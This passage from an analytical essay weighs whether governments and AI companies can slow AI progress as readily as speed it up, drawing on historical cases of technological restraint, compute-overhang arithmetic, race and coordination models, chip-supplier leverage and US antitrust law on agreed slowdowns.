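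Both cases involve the spread of something that already existed. One worker or one copy of a program could carry it across a border. Stopping people from inventing a new machine is a different task, which Britain never attempted because it wanted its own industry to advance as fast as possible. The bans failed, but they may still have caused some delay. Foreign manufacturers might have caught up sooner if they could have bought the machines openly, though the evidence of smuggling doesn't show how much sooner.

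### What people remember

Crash programmes that succeeded, such as the Manhattan Project and Apollo, are better remembered than those that failed, such as the Synthetic Fuels Corporation. The bias is reversed for restraint, where failures are easier to notice than successes because they result in a new weapon or industry.

Suppose governments launched 100 crash programmes and made 100 attempts at restraint, and 40 of each succeeded. If people remember nine in ten of the cases that ended with a new technology and one in ten of those that didn't, they will remember 36 successful crash programmes and six failures, a success rate of 86 per cent. They will remember four successful attempts at restraint and 54 failures, a success rate of 7 per cent. The numbers are invented, but selective memory of this kind could make two equally successful policies leave very different impressions.

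Matthijs Maas, a researcher in law and AI governance, argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that this has made people too pessimistic about restraint. He gives dozens of examples. The American, British and Soviet governments gave up on radiological weapons that would have scattered "death dust", and Edward Teller's proposed bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. In England, investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Maas has collected about 160 possible cases, though he says many need much more investigation.

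Sceptics reply that many of these technologies didn't work well or didn't pay. Until recently, for example, batteries stored too little energy for long journeys. This is a simpler explanation for why early electric cars lost to petrol cars than Maas's suggestion that it was partly because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine. Maas accepts that motives are hard to establish and that some projects ended because of cost or bureaucratic infighting, but he also warns against assuming that any abandoned technology must have been useless.

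A cancelled programme can count as both restraint and failed acceleration. The US government spent years trying to develop a nuclear-powered aircraft, then cancelled it over cost and the danger of a crash. Maas lists this as restraint, but it was also a crash programme that failed. He also lists the end of an American military programme to build "machines that think" in the 1980s and early 1990s, which could equally show how hard it is to speed up AI before the necessary computers exist. Counting these cases only as restraint makes both slowing down and speeding up look easier than they are.

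Governments also choose their targets, tending to launch crash programmes when scientists say success is near and to ban technologies that few powerful people want. Both habits make success more likely than it would be with a technology chosen at random.

Nuclear weapons are a harder test, and Barnett and colleagues propose them as the right one because nothing else can replace them. They point out that many countries built nuclear weapons despite international efforts to stop them. But according to Maas, countries undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Nine countries have the weapons today. Some of the others had barely started, and several could rely on American protection, which is a kind of substitute. The record is mixed: most countries that considered the bomb ended up without it, but nobody prevented the first countries from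 building it or adding to their stockpiles.

Drago objects that Barnett and colleagues' position is unfalsifiable, because they can say that any technology the world adopts offered a decisive advantage and any it gives up did not. He is right that the argument fails if they judge the advantage only by the outcome. Someone could test it, though, by estimating each technology's profit or military value from what people knew at the time, then checking which ones went ahead. AI Impacts' estimates are a start, but three cases are far too few, and the group selected them because somebody had held back.

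### Is AI unlike every earlier case?

Even if restraint has been common, AI may be unusually hard to restrain because it combines the three obstacles that Grace's critics raise: the danger is disputed, stopping superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would have a huge economic cost, and countries would need to agree quickly. One critic of her 2026 post said that none of her examples has all three.

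A rough comparison, with CFCs added from the Montreal Protocol, bears this out.

| Case | Was the danger disputed or hard to see? | Was the economic loss large? | Did many countries have to agree quickly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Partly; accidents were visible | Moderate | No |
| Modified crops in Europe | Yes | Moderate | No |
| Human cloning | Partly | Small | No |
| Geoengineering | Yes | Possibly very large | No |
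| CFCs | Yes, until the mid-1980s | Small, thanks to substitutes | Yes |

But a short list would probably contain no perfect match even if restraint were easy. If each of the three features were present in a quarter of cases, and they were unrelated, only one case in 64 would have them all, so a list of a dozen would usually contain none. The lack of a match means that this kind of restraint is untested, not that it fails.

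The separate obstacles do have precedents. AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering could be worth between $1 trillion and $10 trillion a year by mid-century, yet opposition from scientists and environmental groups has held back even the experiments needed to test it. But no company stands to collect that money, so geoengineering is much easier to resist than AI. One reply to the critic is that societies have often given up future gains, though they have more rarely damaged the existing economy, and that nobody is proposing to take away today's AI models. This helps less than it seems to, because investors have already paid for data centres in the expectation of better models, and a halt would cause them immediate losses.

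The same reply calls the point about disputed danger a self-fulfilling prophecy. That point amounts to saying that the arguments about AI risk can't win because they haven't won yet. Such disputes can end, as the one over CFCs did. Two chemists warned in 1974 that these chemicals would damage the ozone layer, and manufacturers contested the science for years. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later.

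So disagreement today doesn't rule out agreement later, and agreement can come fast once it starts. But governments took 13 years from the first warning to the treaty, and for most of that time they lacked clear evidence of damage. With AI, such evidence might come too late, or it might come early from a smaller accident. Maas, who is more hopeful about restraint than most, notes that several conditions that helped in the past are weaker or missing for AI. Governments found it easier to abandon technologies that needed long and uncertain development with nothing to sell along the way, that belonged to a single institution, or that the public already disliked.

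## How long does a speed-up or a slowdown last?

Even people who accept that governments can slow a technology often argue that the slowdown won't last. Published discoveries stay known, but a restriction depends on continued support from the countries that enforce it, which an election or a change of mind could end. Progress would then work like a ratchet, turning in only one direction. Suppose ten countries enforce a ban, each has a 5 per cent chance of dropping out in any year, and one dropout is enough to end it. The ban has a 60 per cent chance of lasting one year and an 8 per cent chance of lasting five.

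This argument compares the results of speeding research up with the means of slowing it down. Discoveries last, but the subsidies that bring them forward need renewing, as bans do, and research slows again when the money stops. The results of a slowdown can also last, because a field that a ban has held back by five years is still five years behind when the ban ends, unless it catches up.

Restrictions also tend to last longer than the argument assumes. In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger points out that legislatures find it easier to pass a rule than to repeal one. The coalition that won a temporary ban will still exist when the ban is due to end, and the industry that opposed it will probably be poorer. He cites Zach Freitas-Groff's study of US state referendums, which found that about 40 per cent of narrowly approved policies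 were still in force a century later. But inertia also protects incentives. Congress passed the Bush tax cuts for ten years, then made most of them permanent.

### Can people forget how to build something?

Discoveries may not be as permanent as they seem either. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that even nuclear weapons, the usual example of an invention that nobody can take back, could be uninvented. They argued that designing a bomb depends partly on tacit knowledge, which people can't fully write down, like how to ride a bicycle. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, this skill would die with them, and later generations would have to reinvent much of it even with the documents.

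The study, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), draws on interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. They said a new designer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to finish learning. One had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook and failed. In the late 1980s the United States had only about 50 to 70 good designers.

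Countries that tried to copy the American bomb also struggled. In 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed diagram and description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain took five, although more than 20 of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the original. Both countries also had to build an industry to produce plutonium, so these times don't show how much of the delay came from missing skills.

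Fogbank, a secret material in an American warhead, is a clearer example because the United States was trying to repeat its own work. It made Fogbank in the 1980s and later closed the plant. When it needed more, production problems cost $69 million and the first refurbished warhead came a year late, according to the GAO, the US government's auditor. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes the auditor's finding that the agency in charge "had lost knowledge" of the process, because it had kept few records and almost all the experts had left. The agency denied this and said the new material was at least as good as the old. Even if the auditor was right, the loss was cheap to repair by the standards of nuclear weapons.

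Forgetting also depends on who leaves. Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, found that an aircraft maker's production experience loses value over time, so its costs can rise after a period of low production. But the Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* describes a study of strikes at two aircraft makers, where costs rose slightly around the strikes and then quickly returned to normal. The assembly workers had walked out, but the managers and supervisors had stayed and kept the production lines going.

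The world is unlikely to forget how to make nuclear weapons. MacKenzie concedes that everybody now knows a bomb is possible, which the Soviet government doubted until 1945. Engineers can learn some of the relevant skills from nuclear power and conventional explosives, and a crude bomb might need less skill than a sophisticated one. American laboratories have also trained new designers without nuclear tests, using computers and smaller experiments, as the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test* explains. But relying on computers can be risky. During an earlier break from testing, from 1958 to 1961, designers came to trust their programs more and more, and then a new test showed that they had badly underestimated how ageing affected the weapons.

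Losing skills can still make restraint last longer. The newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (Mackenzie and Spinardi, 1995) notes that American intelligence could monitor even South Africa's small, secret nuclear programme. If rebuilding weapons takes years, other countries have time to notice and respond. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) therefore lists the erosion of tacit knowledge as one of the things that make disarmament hard to reverse.

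The ratchet argument is mostly right about knowledge over the few years that a typical policy lasts. MacKenzie and Spinardi think this kind of forgetting might take two generations. AI would be harder to forget than the bomb in one respect, because a trained model is a computer file, and a copy works as well as the original for anyone with suitable machines. Training a better model depends on people's skill, but after a pause of a year or two, most of those people would still be alive and many would still work in the field.

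### What a temporary subsidy leaves behind

A temporary research subsidy can permanently raise the level of a technology without permanently speeding up its progress. Under the research law, the level of technology, A, grows at a pace of θ × R^λ ÷ A^β, where R is research effort. A^β therefore rises by βθR^λ each year, so the level at any date depends on the sum of all the research effort up to then. A temporary subsidy adds a fixed amount to that sum but doesn't change what later research adds.

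Suppose λ and β are both 1, and a field has done 20 years' work at constant effort. A subsidy then doubles effort for two years, after which effort returns to its earlier level. The field has done four years' work in two, so it is two years ahead, and its technology is 9 per cent better than it would have been (24 ÷ 22). Eighteen years after the subsidy ends, the field is still two years ahead, but its technology is only 5 per cent better (42 ÷ 40). Growth after the subsidy is slightly slower than it would have been, because researchers have already found the easier ideas.

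If research effort is growing anyway, the lead also shrinks in years. When effort doubles every 14 years, extra work that at first equaled two years' research equals about one year's research after 14 years and half a year's after 28. The delay from a two-year halt shrinks in the same way if effort then returns to its old path, because the halt removes about as much work as the speed-up added, and a larger research force later needs less time to make it up.

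Three things could make a temporary change last longer. The wartime research clusters that Gross and Sampat studied kept attracting inventors after government funding ended. Some technologies also improve because people use them. MacKenzie describes how early sales pay for improvements that bring further sales, while rival technologies stagnate, so a brief subsidy can decide which technology wins. And if AI research effort grows mainly because AI improves, a two-year delay postpones that growth too, so the delay stays at two years.

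### What a two-year halt costs

Another reason progress may run faster after a slowdown than before it is that some of a technology's inputs may keep improving while developers can't use them. For example, during a ban on training large AI models, companies might design better chips and researchers might find better training methods. People call this unused potential an overhang.

Suppose a technology advances at a constant pace until governments halt it for two years. During the halt, a share of the missing progress builds up as unused chips and ideas. Afterwards, developers return to the normal pace and also draw on this store at a steady rate until it runs out. The table shows how late they reach a goal that was five years away when the halt began.

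| Share that accumulates | Time needed to use it | Pace when work resumes | Delay in reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Normal | 2 years |
| Half | 10 years | 1.1 times normal | 1.5 years |
| Half | 1 year | 2 times normal, for a year | 1 year |
| 95% | 10 years | 1.19 times normal | 1.2 years |
| 95% | 6 months | 4.8 times normal, for six months | 5 weeks |

If a share s accumulates, the delay eventually falls to 2 × (1 − s) years. But a large store does little to shorten the delay to a nearby goal if developers are slow to use it. They might need to build data centres for the new chips, or find that methods that worked separately don't work together.

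The delay also depends on how far away the advance was when the halt began. An advance that was a month away arrives almost two years late in every row of the table. A halt can therefore briefly delay the next generation of models even if the overhang is large, but it may do little to postpone a distant danger.

### Have other technologies caught up?

Heninger found no good example of this kind of catch-up in several hundred graphs of technological progress, which covered the cost, output or record performance of technologies ranging from vehicles to particle accelerators. He was looking for cases in which something external, such as a war or a law, stopped progress, better inputs built up, and rapid growth then brought the technology back towards its old trend.

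The land speed record came closest to catching up after a slowdown. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and didn't resume in earnest until 1963. By then engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, and a jet-powered car broke the record. Two years of very fast progress followed, but they didn't bring the record fully back to its earlier trend. The catch-up came long after the war because jet engines weren't widely available to private buyers until after 1958, and few people had much money to spend on breaking the record.

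Optical cables fit the expected pattern better, since progress paused and then quickly returned to the trend. But the pause came from the technology itself, because the next generation of cable needed three changes at once. The United States' ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933 might have been a test, since industry kept improving during it, but Heninger couldn't find comparable prices from before and after. Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

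He offers three explanations for the lack of catch-up. Governments rarely lift a ban completely. Investors and students lose interest in a field that a government has stopped once and might stop again, and talented people take longer to return than money does. A halt also reduces demand for the field's inputs, so they improve more slowly too. People expect little catch-up in other fields too, such as nuclear power. Its advocates hope that lighter rules would cut construction costs to about a tenth, which was their level in the 1960s. They don't claim that costs would fall to where they would be now if the decline of the 1960s had continued.

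AI Impacts concludes that after a pause, AI progress would more probably resume at a similar or slower pace than at a faster one, if it resumed at all. The evidence is thinner than its several hundred graphs suggest, because most of them show no external halt that was later lifted and so can't show whether progress catches up afterward. The search found only a few real tests, and one of them, alcohol, had too little data to settle the question. American stem-cell research recovered from limits on its funding, but it did so with money from other sources while the limits were still in force.

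The history of genetic engineering also counts a little against the idea that a halt drives everyone away. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences asked for a halt to experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. A conference the next year replaced the halt with strict guidelines, some of which remain. Yet by 1978 scientists had engineered bacteria to make human insulin. A short halt with a clear end, which the scientists themselves had called for, evidently did not reduce their enthusiasm.

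### Would AI rush ahead after a pause?

One reader of Heninger's study objected that AI may be different. Many technologies are limited by research on the technology itself, so little builds up during a halt that would help them catch up afterwards. AI may instead be limited by compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause.

The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026), argues more fully that a rush would follow a halt to large training runs. During the halt, engineers would keep improving chips and researchers would keep finding ways to train a given model with less computing. When the halt ended, the same money would buy a much more capable model, and the better prospects would attract more money than before.

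How many new ideas would accumulate during a pause depends on what the pause covers. If final training runs take only about a tenth of a company's research compute, as an estimate for OpenAI in 2024 suggests, a ban on large runs would leave most experiments untouched, and companies could use the spare chips for more of them. A limit on all research compute would leave fewer new ideas to use when the pause ended.

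Chip progress might slow too. AI is one of the main markets for the processors that train it, and the only market for some of Google's chips. Manufacturers learn by producing and spread the cost of new designs and factories over their sales, so a long fall in demand would delay the next generation of chips or make it more expensive. This would take years to matter. According to felipecalerof, a six-month pause would probably create a full six months of overhang, while five years of limits on research compute would create less per year. But demand might hardly fall if AI companies could still sell their existing models or had been short of chips to begin with.

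Researchers would also miss what they can learn only from large models. Models that reason through a problem step by step would not have worked at the size of GPT-2, however many small experiments researchers had run. Some ideas developed during a pause would therefore fail at full size, and other ideas would not occur to anyone while the pause lasted. This reduces the overhang, but it also limits how much a pause can improve safety, because researchers would spend it studying weaker models than the ones that worry them.

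For a two-year pause, a delay of about one to one and a half years therefore seems more plausible than either extreme. This range comes from the table's two rows for half the missing progress, and choosing it is a judgement, not a measurement. A short ban on large training runs would be more likely to end in a rush than a long limit on all research would.

A large overhang also makes restraint harder to maintain. As chips and methods improve, building a model that breaks the limit gets cheaper. If the cost halves every year, a model that costs $1 billion now will cost about $31 million in five years, which many more companies and governments could afford. The gain from breaking the limit also grows, because whoever breaks it can jump further ahead. Forgetting makes a long halt easier to sustain, but over the first few years the growing overhang probably matters more.

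### Adjustable limits instead of a pause

The timing of a pause matters as well as its length. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Felipecalerof objects that time is most useful in what he calls a critical window, when models are close enough to dangerous abilities for researchers to study the problem but not yet very dangerous. Nobody can be sure when that window will open, and a pause that ends before it opens may do more harm than good.

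The table's third row shows why. When half the missing progress accumulates and developers use it within a year, they make two years' progress in the first year after the halt. A critical window that would normally have lasted a year could then pass in six months. If the window comes after they have used up the accumulated progress, it lasts the usual year, and a pause would have to take place during the window to lengthen it.

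For this reason felipecalerof prefers limits that officials can tighten or loosen as evidence arrives. Each company would have a yearly cap on its research compute and pay a rising tax as it approached the cap. A separate cap on single training runs would stop companies from using their whole yearly compute on one enormous model. Companies with an approved plan for managing faster progress safely could earn a higher yearly cap. The caps could also rise over time to release some of the overhang gradually.

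Spreading a slowdown out doesn't by itself add more time to the window on average. Suppose the window covers one year's normal progress and is equally likely to be the first, second, third or fourth year's worth from now. Leaving aside any overhang, a two-year halt during the first year's worth has a one in four chance of adding two years to the window. Running at half speed for four years covers two years' worth of progress, so it has a one in two chance of adding one year. The average gain is six months in both cases. Half speed is more likely to add some time, and it is better on average if the first extra year of preparation is worth more than the second. Its larger advantage is that officials may see the window approaching and can then slow progress further when it arrives.

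But officials who can tighten a limit every year can also loosen it. Adjustable limits have less of the inertia that keeps ordinary rules in force, and companies would lobby at each review. felipecalerof suggests setting a schedule in advance that takes effect unless somebody overrides it, which would help. Taxes can also weaken over time, because they slow research less as companies become willing to pay more for compute.

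A full pause would still be better in some circumstances, as felipecalerof accepts. If danger arrives suddenly, with no warning signs in slightly weaker models, officials would have no basis for adjusting the limits. And if preparing takes many years, slowing down might not provide enough time, however well officials timed it.

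## Does slowing down need more agreement than speeding up?

A yearly cap on compute slows AI only if it covers every developer that could otherwise take the lead, whereas a single funder can speed up a whole field. This is the best structural argument that slowing a technology down is harder than speeding it up. It could hold even if each laboratory responded as strongly to discouragement as to encouragement.

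### The best effort and the weakest link

In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that individual efforts can add up to a shared good in different ways. On a low island where each family maintains the sea wall along its own land, everyone's protection from flooding depends on the lowest stretch of wall. When several anti-missile batteries fire at one incoming missile, the city survives if the best shot hits.

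Scott Barrett applied the same distinction to countries in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Deflecting an asteroid takes a single best effort, so one capable country is enough. Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest link, since the virus could have spread again from the last country that had it. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions depends on the total effort of all countries, and each country's contribution counts a little. Some goods need mutual restraint, such as every country refraining from testing nuclear weapons.

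Suppose that the fastest developer's work defines the state of the art. The pace of the field is then the highest of the developers' speeds:

pace of the field = max(v₁, v₂, …, vₙ)

When a field moves at the speed of its fastest developer, one developer can speed it up alone, but slowing it down requires every developer that would otherwise exceed the new speed to slow down. Speed is therefore a best-effort good, and slowness is a weakest-link good. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies described a similar problem, writing that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

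But best efforts can need agreement too, because each country may wait for another to pay for the asteroid mission, and some projects cost more than any one country will spend. Seven partners, including the United States, China and the European Union, agreed to share the cost of the experimental fusion reactor ITER.

### Two developers and five promises

Suppose the leader in a field works at a speed of 1.0 and the next developer at 0.9. If the leader speeds up by 50 per cent, so does the field. If the leader slows to two-thirds of its original speed, the exact reverse of that speed-up, or stops altogether, the next developer sets the pace and the field slows by only 10 per cent.

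These figures leave out the leader's head start. If the leader stops when it is three months ahead, the follower needs 3.3 months to reach the same point, and the state of the art doesn't advance until then. A leader acting alone can therefore delay the field by roughly the length of its lead, but the follower then overtakes it.

Developers have to stop together to slow progress more than one of them could alone. If five promise to stop, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of keeping its promise, the chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. With ten developers, it is 35 per cent.

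An agreement can still slow the field when a developer breaks its promise. Say the five developers' speeds are 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. There is a 10 per cent chance that the leader carries on and the field runs at 1.0, a 9 per cent chance that the leader stops but the second developer carries on at 0.9, and so on. On average, the field runs at about 0.34, a third of its normal speed. A milder agreement also needs fewer promises. To hold the field to 0.8, only the two fastest developers have to slow down, and both do so 81 per cent of the time.

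Real promises aren't independent, either. If the same event would tempt all five developers or none of them, they could all keep their promises as much as 90 per cent of the time. But if each developer stops only for as long as the others do, one breaking its promise may lead the rest to resume.

### Why well-meaning developers might carry on

Disagreement can undo restraint even among people who all want the best for the world. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) called this the unilateralist's curse. In their model, several people can each take some action alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, and its effects are the same however many of them take it. Each person estimates whether the action would do more good than harm, and acts if they think it would. Everyone's estimate contains some error, so whether the action happens depends on the most optimistic person.

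If the discovery would do harm, and each of five scientists has an independent 10 per cent chance of judging that it wouldn't, somebody publishes it 41 per cent of the time. With 20 scientists, that rises to 88 per cent. The proposed remedy is for people in this position to defer to the group. If the five scientists took a majority vote, they would publish only if at least three of them made the same mistake, which happens less than 1 per cent of the time.

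The same reasoning can count against acceleration. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg note that a similar problem arises when any one person can spoil an initiative that needs everyone's cooperation. If five committees must all approve a useful experiment, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting it, the experiment is blocked 41 per cent of the time. So the curse favours whatever one person can do alone, such as publishing a discovery or blocking a power station that needs a dozen permits.

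Rivalry adds another reason not to slow down. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Winning safely is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams.

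When two teams know each other's capabilities, the size of the lead limits how careful the leader can be without being overtaken. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The follower can win only by dropping its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to the follower, while losing is worth s(1 − e), where e is enmity. The follower will lower its safety if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which happens when s is above Δ ÷ e. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can't go above a safety level of 0.2 without giving the follower a reason to overtake, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. With a lead of 0.4 and the same enmity, the chance falls to 20 per cent.

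Armstrong and his co-authors found that extra teams and extra enmity can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more to winning than skill does. The danger also grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own. This result counts against agreements that rely on openness, but the teams in the model can't make agreements at all. The model also assumes that the first powerful AI settles everything. At the maximum enmity of 1, a team regards a rival's safe success as no better than a catastrophe, which is hard to believe of most companies. In the model, a leader with a large enough lead can be careful without anybody's consent, so the need for agreement depends on how close the race is.

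### When one developer's choice matters more, or less

The two-developer example assumes that the follower would work just as fast without the leader. If half the follower's pace comes from copying the leader, its own work accounts for 0.45 of the leader's pace. Once the leader stops and the follower catches up, the follower has nothing left to copy, so the field's speed falls by 55 per cent instead of 10.

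Followers in AI do seem to copy. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* cites a 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together against Chinese attempts to replicate their proprietary work. The three companies would be unlikely to do this if copying didn't help their rivals, but their cooperation doesn't show how much of a follower's pace comes from copying.

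The example also assumes that one developer leads in everything, which makes its acceleration look unusually powerful. But Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, counted at least five frontier laboratories in Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026), and said that each week one of their models overtakes another on some test. If the lead changes this often, one company's extra effort may only let it make a discovery shortly before a rival would have, as with aluminium smelting in 1886.

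Suppose five equal developers race for each discovery, luck decides which of them makes it, and all five then move on to the next. The pace of discovery depends on their combined effort, much as in the research law. If one developer works 50 per cent faster, their total effort rises from 5 to 5.5, so the field speeds up by only 10 per cent. If one stops, the total falls to 4 and the field slows by 20 per cent.

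| How the field advances | One developer goes 1.5 times as fast | It slows to two-thirds | It stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader sets the pace and nobody copies | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The leader sets the pace and half the follower's pace is copying | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Five equal developers race for each discovery | 1.1 | 0.93 | 0.8 |

The numbers show the field's eventual speed, compared with a normal speed of 1. In the first two rows, the leader is the developer that changes speed. A follower would have far less influence in either direction. If the follower working at 0.9 sped up by 10 per cent, it would still be behind, and the field would gain nothing unless the leader then sped up too.

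For changes of matching size, acceleration has a large advantage in the first row, a smaller one in the second, and almost none in the third, where a 10 per cent rise is about the same ratio as a 7 per cent fall. AI probably lies somewhere between the three, because developers learn from each other and take turns in the lead but also keep many methods secret. The structural argument is therefore right about the direction of the difference, but the simple two-developer version exaggerates its size.

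### A supplier that everyone needs

If all the developers in a field depend on one supplier, it can slow them down without their agreement by selling less or charging more. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Nicholas Felstead of the Center for Law & AI Risk cites descriptions of the Taiwanese company TSMC as having a near monopoly on advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML has an even more complete monopoly on the machines that print the chips' finest features. Felstead also cites the research organisation RAND's view that the market for large AI models has some features of a natural monopoly. In such a market, the number of developers who would have to agree could shrink without anyone intervening.

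In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) work out what such a supplier could do. They model developers who buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Performance rises with the compute a developer devotes to it, and safety may get harder to achieve as performance improves.

In one of their main cases, both performance and safety grow with the square root of compute. Suppose a price rise makes two identical developers halve their compute without changing how they divide it. Performance falls by about 29 per cent for both, without any agreement between them. The effect on safety depends on how much harder it is to make a better model safe. If each 1 per cent of extra performance reduces safety by 1.5 per cent, halving compute raises each developer's odds of avoiding disaster by 19 per cent. If it reduces safety by only 0.5 per cent, the odds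 fall by 16 per cent, because having less compute for safety increases the risk more than having weaker models reduces it.

Jensen and colleagues also found a way to reduce danger by speeding up one developer. If somebody subsidises that developer's compute so heavily that nobody else can compete, the developer can spend its resources on safety instead of the race. But a small subsidy can increase the danger by bringing the competitors closer together.

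A supplier like this has similar power to speed everyone up or slow everyone down, by making chips cheaper or more expensive. But ASML and TSMC earn money from growth, so a supplier that held back AI would usually be acting under government orders or in return for compensation. Existing chips would also keep working, and a high enough price would attract new suppliers. Even so, this route involves one government with authority over one supplier, which is far fewer actors than in the structural argument.

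### What American competition law allows

In the United States, the law makes it harder for competitors to slow down together than to do research together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever the reason for them. Companies that lose a private lawsuit pay three times the damage they caused.

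Congress has protected joint research since 1984 under what is now the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Courts must judge a qualifying research venture by the rule of reason, and the Act can limit the damages the venture owes to the actual harm. As Felstead points out, the Act excludes agreements that restrict output. Two AI companies could therefore be protected while working together to build something sooner, but lose that protection if they agreed to build it later. They might still lose an antitrust case over joint research, for example if they were so large that the research venture ended real competition between them.

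The Justice Department has sued companies over an alleged slowdown before. In January 1969 it accused the four main American carmakers and their trade association of conspiring since 1953 to delay pollution-control equipment. The companies had presented their arrangement as cooperative research. They settled within the year, accepting a court order without admitting wrongdoing. An AI slowdown would be meant to improve safety, whereas the carmakers allegedly delayed a safety measure for profit.

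But a good purpose may not help much. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Felstead describes a Supreme Court case about engineers who refused to compete on price. They argued competition would lead to dangerous work, and the Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. He thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks to people who aren't part of any transaction, but a company's lawyers would still have to plan for years of litigation first.

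Felstead applies this to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous abilities and others pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself, he sees little legal risk, because there is no agreement. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend than a pact but still lets one company's failed test hold back another's product. A formal agreement between the companies carries the most risk. The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, notification and checks on compliance, are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement.

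This may deter safety work that courts would allow. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), Felstead argues that the mere possibility of a case can discourage companies from testing jointly or sharing accident reports. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce the law, withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration in December 2024. In February 2026 they asked for comments on whether to write new ones, according to a submission from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University.

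The argument became much more public in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to jointly limit the rate of AI progress. He acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, and he asked for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the work could begin without an exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

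Within a week, four subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that an agreed slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents, and cites Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the legal risk. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the subscribers accept that any company may slow down by itself but object to the companies agreeing to do so. If they are right, the law allows a company to slow down alone, which has the least effect in the two-developer example, but forbids an agreed slowdown, which has the most.

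Winning an antitrust exemption looks difficult. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for one while also asking for new regulations, since the regulations could keep out new competitors (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Senators had tried to put a narrow exemption into the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). After companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad one, the Trump administration dismissed the idea as "moat-digging", in the words of Law360's headline. Outside government, Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the request a ruse.

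It is reasonable to suspect companies that agree to develop more slowly of collusion, because slowing down can also save them money and protect their existing products. A real safety agreement might look much like a cartel from outside, at least at first.

Lawyers disagree about how much antitrust rules need to change. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of competition experts about agreements to slow AI, and hardly any wanted Congress to write a special exemption. The most common answer was that existing law was adequate but guidance from the agencies would help. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another doubted that the agencies could lawfully accept less competition in exchange for safety at all. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, says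 he thinks companies already have several ways to do collective safety work. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, favour a bill to protect legitimate cooperation on security. Much of this advice concerns joint testing and sharing information, which are easier to defend than an agreement to hold back products.

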